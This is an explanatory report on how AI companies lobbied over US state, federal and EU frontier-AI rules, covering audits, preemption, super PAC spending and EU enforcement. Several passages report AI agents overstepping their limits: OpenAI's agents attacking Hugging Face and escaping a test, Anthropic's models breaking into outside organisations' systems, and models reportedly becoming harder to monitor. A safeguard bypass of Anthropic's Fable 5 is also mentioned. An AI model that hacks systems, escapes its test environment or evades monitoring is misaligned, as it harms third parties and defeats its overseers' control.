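New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Developers mostly left public opposition to associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, and Tech:NYC, a local association with ties to both companies, also opposed it. Both associations argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, also criticised it. The Future of Life Institute counts the associations' letters as opposition by Google and Meta. Companies sometimes disagree with associations they fund, so this is a looser standard than the institute could apply to SB 1047.

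New York's bill also originally required an audit. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), negotiators "quietly stripped" the requirement after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that New York aligned its bill with California's law, and that advocates had pushed for audits in both states. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and a higher fine for repeat violations than California's.

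### Illinois passes the first audit law

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. This protection would have applied if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It preferred SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and made them liable for certain harms to children.

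Two law professors whom Munis consulted criticized the shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that for very dangerous activities, the law typically ignores the state of mind of whoever caused the harm, so requiring victims to prove intent or recklessness sets "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped draft liability bills in other states, called it "pretty indefensible" to grant near-total protection in exchange for a weak duty to publish a plan.

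The legislature chose a different bill, SB 315. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, its new sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four amendments on 11 May. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both companies supported the bill by the House vote. MultiState describes OpenAI's support as a "sudden change of heart". Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

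From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must have proven competence in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy, and do not automatically see the full report.

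NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. They had a point about the shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on these laws, warns that financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and that safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. NYU Stern's centre replies that the start date leaves time to train people, and that the audit is modest anyway because it checks whether developers follow their own frameworks, not whether their models are dangerous. An auditor could check little in a framework full of phrases like "we may also solicit external expert input".

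OpenAI's endorsement was therefore a real change, because the company accepted a duty that it and the industry's associations had resisted elsewhere, a few weeks after asking for a liability shield. But the endorsement committed OpenAI to fairly little. The company writes the rules that the auditor applies, the first audits are more than a year away, and the law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead.

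### Massachusetts wants outsiders to test the models

The Massachusetts provision is more demanding because independent evaluators would examine the models themselves. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a requirement to hire these evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Another Senate text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224*, would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and risk reports that developers must update at least every 180 days.

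PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* lists Anthropic and safety groups as supporters of the bill and OpenAI and Google as opponents. On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to Senator Barry Finegold, the provision's sponsor, and to the committee negotiating the final text. It asked them to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). OpenAI argued publicly that another set of rules would cause confusion, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026).

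This fits Lehane's position in July that technical reviews belong to federal experts. But federal testing is still voluntary, so if Massachusetts drops the provision, developers will have no legal duty to let outsiders test their models until there is a federal law. Google's opposition is also consistent with Hassabis's plan for a single national body. Still, both companies opposed an outside testing requirement that a legislature was actually considering, while Anthropic did not oppose it, even though it would have to pay for the same evaluations.

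The provision may still fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that it is part of an economic development bill. The House version, which passed by 148 votes to 2, contains no frontier AI rules. Negotiators from the two chambers began working on a compromise on 30 July and were still talking in early December. If they don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill will expire at the end of the session.

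On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced several AI bills. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), their aims include independent oversight of frontier developers. In *RTFB*, a close reading of two of the bills, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. The other, SB 27, would limit how much computing power developers may use for AI research and could let the state cap advances in capability. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

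### What has happened under the laws in force

Only one of the three state laws, California's, is in effect, and it has been for less than a year. Its incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, so the public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. Outsiders can more easily check the frameworks that developers publish, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but under older state laws.

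SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack behind that lawsuit, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's thresholds are the likely reason. The three states use almost identical definitions. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acting on its own clearly raised the risk of critical harm, so it might have covered the attack. Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls the outcome a mistake.

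There is little sign so far of the damage that opponents of state laws predicted. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes "striking advances" in AI during the year after SB 53 passed. Latham & Watkins tell developers that their existing compliance programmes should need only modest changes for Illinois. Neither observation is strong evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 left out the parts that the companies had fought hardest, and the predictions about audits and release bans remain untested.

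California also has many decisions left to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports, according to Ziosi and the other writers. They want the state to build its capacity for outside assessment and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. One writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers works for OpenAI.

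### Florida asks a court for what legislatures had not passed

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman on 28 September 2026. He asked for a ban on developing new AI models without outside safeguards and on offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The underlying lawsuit accuses the company of encouraging young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. Uthmeier says OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology, according to Perry (2026) in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

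The request covers development as well as release (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). None of the three state laws would allow a halt to development. Uthmeier would have to persuade the judge that alleged harm from an existing chatbot justifies restrictions on future models. The judge would also have to decide what counts as an independent safeguard, with no statute to define it. The request was pending at the end of September.

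### The campaign to override the states

Federal preemption would spare the companies from having to fight state laws one at a time. Meta, OpenAI and Google backed it in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic lobbied against the first attempt, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that states should keep the power to set safety and transparency standards.

That attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans put into President Trump's budget bill. It would have suspended state rules without creating federal ones. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI rules, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*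 (2026), which carries an AFP report, still described preemption of state rules in April 2026 as the industry's top legislative priority, with OpenAI "actively pushing" for it.

In December 2025, Trump turned to an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He used it to create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threaten to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and ask officials to draft a preemption bill. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that Illinois and other states were still pressing ahead.

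The task force's approach became clearer in Colorado. xAI had sued to overturn the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, which covers AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. By early June 2026 the Justice Department had intervened, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Musk had supported California's frontier safety bill two years earlier, so xAI's position, like Anthropic's, has varied by law. A ruling against Colorado would not by itself invalidate SB 53, which deals with disclosure and catastrophic risk, but it might give other developers arguments to use.

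In the same week of June, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, though Newsweek points out that it could still conflict with California's new bills on testing and control. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. The 2026 plans from OpenAI and Anthropic both tie preemption to a federal safety regime, though Anthropic sets the stricter condition.

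### Lobbyists and election money

Spending on federal AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each set a company record for lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026. The consumer group Public Citizen, cited by AFP, counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists and 170% more than three years earlier. These totals include lobbying on chips, copyright and contracts, so only part of the money went towards fighting oversight.

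Election spending is more clearly connected to state laws. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), had assembled about $100 million by April. Its main backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own separate groups. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, an opposing network that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

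The biggest fight for the Leading the Future and Public First networks was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending through federal records, and *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures. Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

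Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It had spent $7.4 million on those races by 26 October, and its network reported $34 million in cash. Only 5% of direct spending by all AI super PACs went to contested general election races. The network had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says violates federal disclosure rules.

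Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, including their biggest general election bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival group, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the super PAC networks had spent relatively little on these races. State legislators thinking of sponsoring an audit bill may pay more attention to what happened to Bores.

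## What did the companies do about the European Union's rules?

The European Union adopted a binding law on general-purpose AI models, the AI Act, before any US state did. The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, including companies based in the United States. OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied to narrow the draft. After the law passed, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a voluntary code that shows developers how to comply, but Meta refused to sign.

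### What the Act requires

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks. Their developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

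The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Systemic risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, so a developer could use its own staff.

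The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. During that year, its AI Office collected information and held compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026 for new models and start on 2 August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

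The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, while California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. Companies can also be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European Commission can also demand far more access than an invited tester usually gets. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may include source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it considers any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object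 to an expert, but the Commission decides.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Such an order would be the main legal threat to the developer that knows its model has a flaw and plans to launch it in ten days, but the Commission would first have to learn about the flaw.

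### What the companies asked for in 2022 and 2023

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, mostly regulated AI by its use. It proposed strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight in high-risk uses, including many in education and employment. Developers worried that a general-purpose model would count as high-risk by default, because somebody might use it for one of these purposes.

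OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper outlining its objections in September 2022. Perrigo (2023) published the paper, along with official records of the company's meetings, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways. It described its safeguards as "industry-leading" and warned that the draft rules might cover all its general-purpose systems.

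The paper also contained narrower requests. OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work, and argued that labelling rules were enough. It wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then check. It also asked to be allowed to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment. This last request was sensible, because waiting for approval would delay fixes to safety flaws.

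Google and Microsoft had both lobbied mainly for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk task, rather than on those that build the underlying model. But a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it, and can do little about its faults. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory based on documents it obtained, also describes covert groups, industry-funded experts and a late intervention by the US government.

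The Future of Life Institute says that Meta opposed strict duties for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and sought exemptions for open-source systems. The institute found no public record of lobbying on the Act by Anthropic or xAI, though xAI was only founded in 2023.

The companies publicly called for regulation. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, then toured other countries over the following weeks, telling heads of government that the world needed AI rules. On the same tour, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now, who read the 2022 paper for Perrigo, summarized its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

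The paper contradicts the Senate testimony, but less than it seems to. It was written eight months earlier, before the release of ChatGPT. A company could also honestly want licences for the most capable models but oppose a high-risk label on every general-purpose model. However, OpenAI apparently did not offer the EU an alternative, which counts against it. A Commission source told Perrigo that at a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

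The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out both the wording that treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and the amendment on human-like content. Instead, it gave developers of powerful models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group. It is unclear how much OpenAI's paper contributed, since bigger companies wanted the same thing. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

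The final Act kept a separate set of rules for general-purpose models and put the heaviest duties on the most capable ones. The companies had stayed out of the high-risk category, but they now had a regulator specifically for their models.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

Because the Act states its duties in general terms, a Code of Practice turns them into specific steps. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, with more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

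Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing therefore changes only how a company proves that it meets its duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists less paperwork and more legal certainty as the advantages for signatories. When the first companies signed, observers also expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

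The safety chapter adds outside testing, which the Act does not require. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if an early search finds no qualified evaluator, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the full assessment. The first exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce, which was also the industry's complaint about the Illinois audit law. The developer still picks the evaluator, although the Commission does so for evaluations it orders.

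Meta and Google put pressure on the drafters of the EU's voluntary AI code. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that Meta attacked the second draft in early 2025, that its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and that Google cast doubt on whether it would join. Such threats are a strong bargaining tool because a voluntary code is of little use if the largest developers ignore it.

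Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that the investigation accuses the Commission of giving Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI privileged access to the drafting. Both groups behind the investigation campaign against corporate lobbying, and the drafters did need to hear from the few companies that would have to apply the safety chapter. But lawmakers who had helped write the Act were worried too, and in March 2025 they warned against weakening the rules under pressure from US technology companies and the Trump administration (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*).

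### Who signed, and why Meta refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. When Google agreed to sign, it warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

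xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that the rest of the Act and the Code was "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. So the part that xAI accepted was the one that brings in outside evaluators.

Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the outside evaluations, which the Act does not spell out. But xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta could have done the same, so its objection cannot have been only to the rules on copyright and transparency.

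Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta still had not signed a year later. The Act still binds Meta, so the company has to assemble its own evidence of compliance and risks the AI Office finding that evidence inadequate. In September 2026 Meta signed the Accord in Washington, which commits it to hire external auditors. It thus accepted an outside check in a pledge with no legal penalty after refusing one in a code tied to a law with large fines. This is only weak evidence that Meta refused the code because of enforcement, since the two documents differ in other ways and a lot had happened in between.

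### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office's new powers did. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not amend the articles that set developers' duties for general-purpose models or those that let the Commission investigate and fine the developers. It does reword a paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

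The package brought more central supervision for the largest developers. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include chatbots such as ChatGPT. In these cases, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company does not comply.

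Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the wider Omnibus project was largely the result of technology lobbying, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the changes were made because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Both explanations may be partly right. The delay helped companies that sell or use high-risk systems but gave frontier developers no extra time on their models.

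### The first months of enforcement

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on the companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. Earlier that year OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting about the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

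Two incidents in July then gave the AI Office obvious first cases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, according to a report on Euronext.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but the Commission did not name them. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

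Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk got extra ones. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked what access these companies give to external evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. These questions are aimed at a weakness in the Code's clause on outside testing, since a developer can easily satisfy the letter of such a clause by hiring an evaluator, giving it little access and ignoring its report.

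The Commission's tone hardened in September, when Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report.

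By late November the Commission had gone back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties fall on companies that place models on the market, while the OpenAI agents escaped from a test. If a court read the Act narrowly, the AI Office could have trouble punishing a company for what an unreleased model did. The office might still argue that the incidents show poor security or risk assessment for models that Europeans already use.

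Requests for information are a preliminary step, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). By early December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings or fines against a developer under the rules for general-purpose models. Its investigation into X, opened in January 2026 over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes. However, four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the questions have become more specific with each round.

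Staff numbers may limit what the AI Office can do next. In July 2026 it had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

The EU also faces political pressure from the United States. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine against OpenAI or Meta under the AI Act would probably get a similar response.

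In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the computing power a developer used and the results of its evaluations.

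## Why does US federal oversight rest on voluntary commitments?

No US federal law requires a developer to let anyone test a frontier model before release. The government still examined several unreleased models in 2026. In June it also used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and it slowed the release of one of OpenAI's models with a request. A binding rule on testing would have required either a new act of Congress or a president willing to use his existing powers to impose one, and there was neither in 2026.

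### The repealed Biden order and the alarm over Mythos

An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 for this purpose in his October 2023 AI order. The order required developers that trained models with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government beforehand and share their safety test results with the Commerce Department. Biden otherwise relied heavily on voluntary pledges, including a set that companies had made at the White House that July. President Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025.

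For more than a year, the Trump administration focused on removing rules, including state rules. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The White House also began discussing an executive order with industry, according to a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring (*Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

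Some officials seem to have wanted much more than a voluntary scheme. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that they publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new drug, so a similar agency for AI could have kept a model off the market. The draft that reached Trump in May explicitly ruled this out.

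### The order that Trump did not sign

Under the May draft, developers could voluntarily give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. Technology companies still pushed to cut the period to 14 days, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* questioned why the Treasury should lead the work on security flaws, and whether a developer that had given the US government a model could still share it with allied governments for their own tests.

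Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with AI executives present, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Press accounts agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI and crypto czar, helped change Trump's mind. White House officials had believed Sacks supported the order, but the night before the signing he began to warn that the voluntary review could one day become mandatory. According to several reports, he phoned Trump the next morning without telling the staff.

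The role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is less certain. The Washington Post reported that they too had called Trump and helped convince him not to sign. Semafor also named all three men and reported that they found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk replied that the story was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation also came afterwards. Axios' sources put both conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The dispute is mostly about whether the conversations came shortly before or after Trump's decision, which is hard to settle from outside because the reports rest on unnamed sources.

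The callers may also have mattered less than the coverage suggested. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks only had to remind Trump of what he already thought.

OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's source, and several companies had planned to send executives to the signing. Semafor also reported that the White House had told OpenAI it could keep seeking state rules, despite Trump's earlier order against them.

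Sacks granted that the worries about Mythos were legitimate. But on his podcast that month, he had argued that pre-release approval solved "a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. He thought people with an exaggerated fear of AI were using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. His argument that approval was unnecessary held only while developers kept withholding their strongest models, and Anthropic released a public model of the same generation less than three weeks later.

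The second half is more plausible. A voluntary scheme creates the staff, the tests and the definition of a dangerous model, after which Congress could make it compulsory with a short amendment. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warned its clients that the change could also happen more slowly, as voluntary frameworks that most companies join become the standard of care expected of everyone. People who want binding rules hope for this outcome.

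### What the June order allows

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The largest change limited the government's access to up to 30 days, down from 90.

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with roughly these steps:

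1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can attack or defend computer systems.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which receive the model early so that they can repair critical systems.

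Under the text, the 30 days run until the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as running until the public release. The public may have to wait considerably longer. The benchmarks also cover only computer security, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not count as a covered model.

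Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, although it normally can when a federal agency sets a standard.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but the order's general provisions expressly preserve their powers under other laws.

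Crowell & Moring nevertheless call the order the most far-reaching federal step into the AI market so far, because Biden had asked for test results but not the models themselves. Trump's officials could therefore see more than Biden's, but only if the developer agreed, and they gained no power to stop a launch. Trump could presumably have used the Defense Production Act to demand information, as Biden had, so making the order voluntary was at least as much a political choice as a legal necessity.

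Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. He writes in the firm's analysis, BGR (2026), that the industry still fears a later mandatory system. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

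Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about the NSA director's wide discretion. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" that discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Ten days later the government acted against Anthropic, but through a different agency and under a different law.

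### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

The Commerce Department restricts exports of sensitive technology, and under its rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. The department can also restrict a single company by private letter, without a public rule. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that Anthropic received such a letter, apparently after a concern about a bypass of its model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of export controls of this sort.

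Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although Americans could in principle have kept their access. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass consisted of asking Fable to read particular code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if every company had to meet this standard, nobody could release a new frontier model, because no developer can yet prevent all bypasses. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger was as small as Anthropic described.

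In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had let the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations attack Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had done what developers are expected to do under a voluntary system, and this did not protect it three days after release. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

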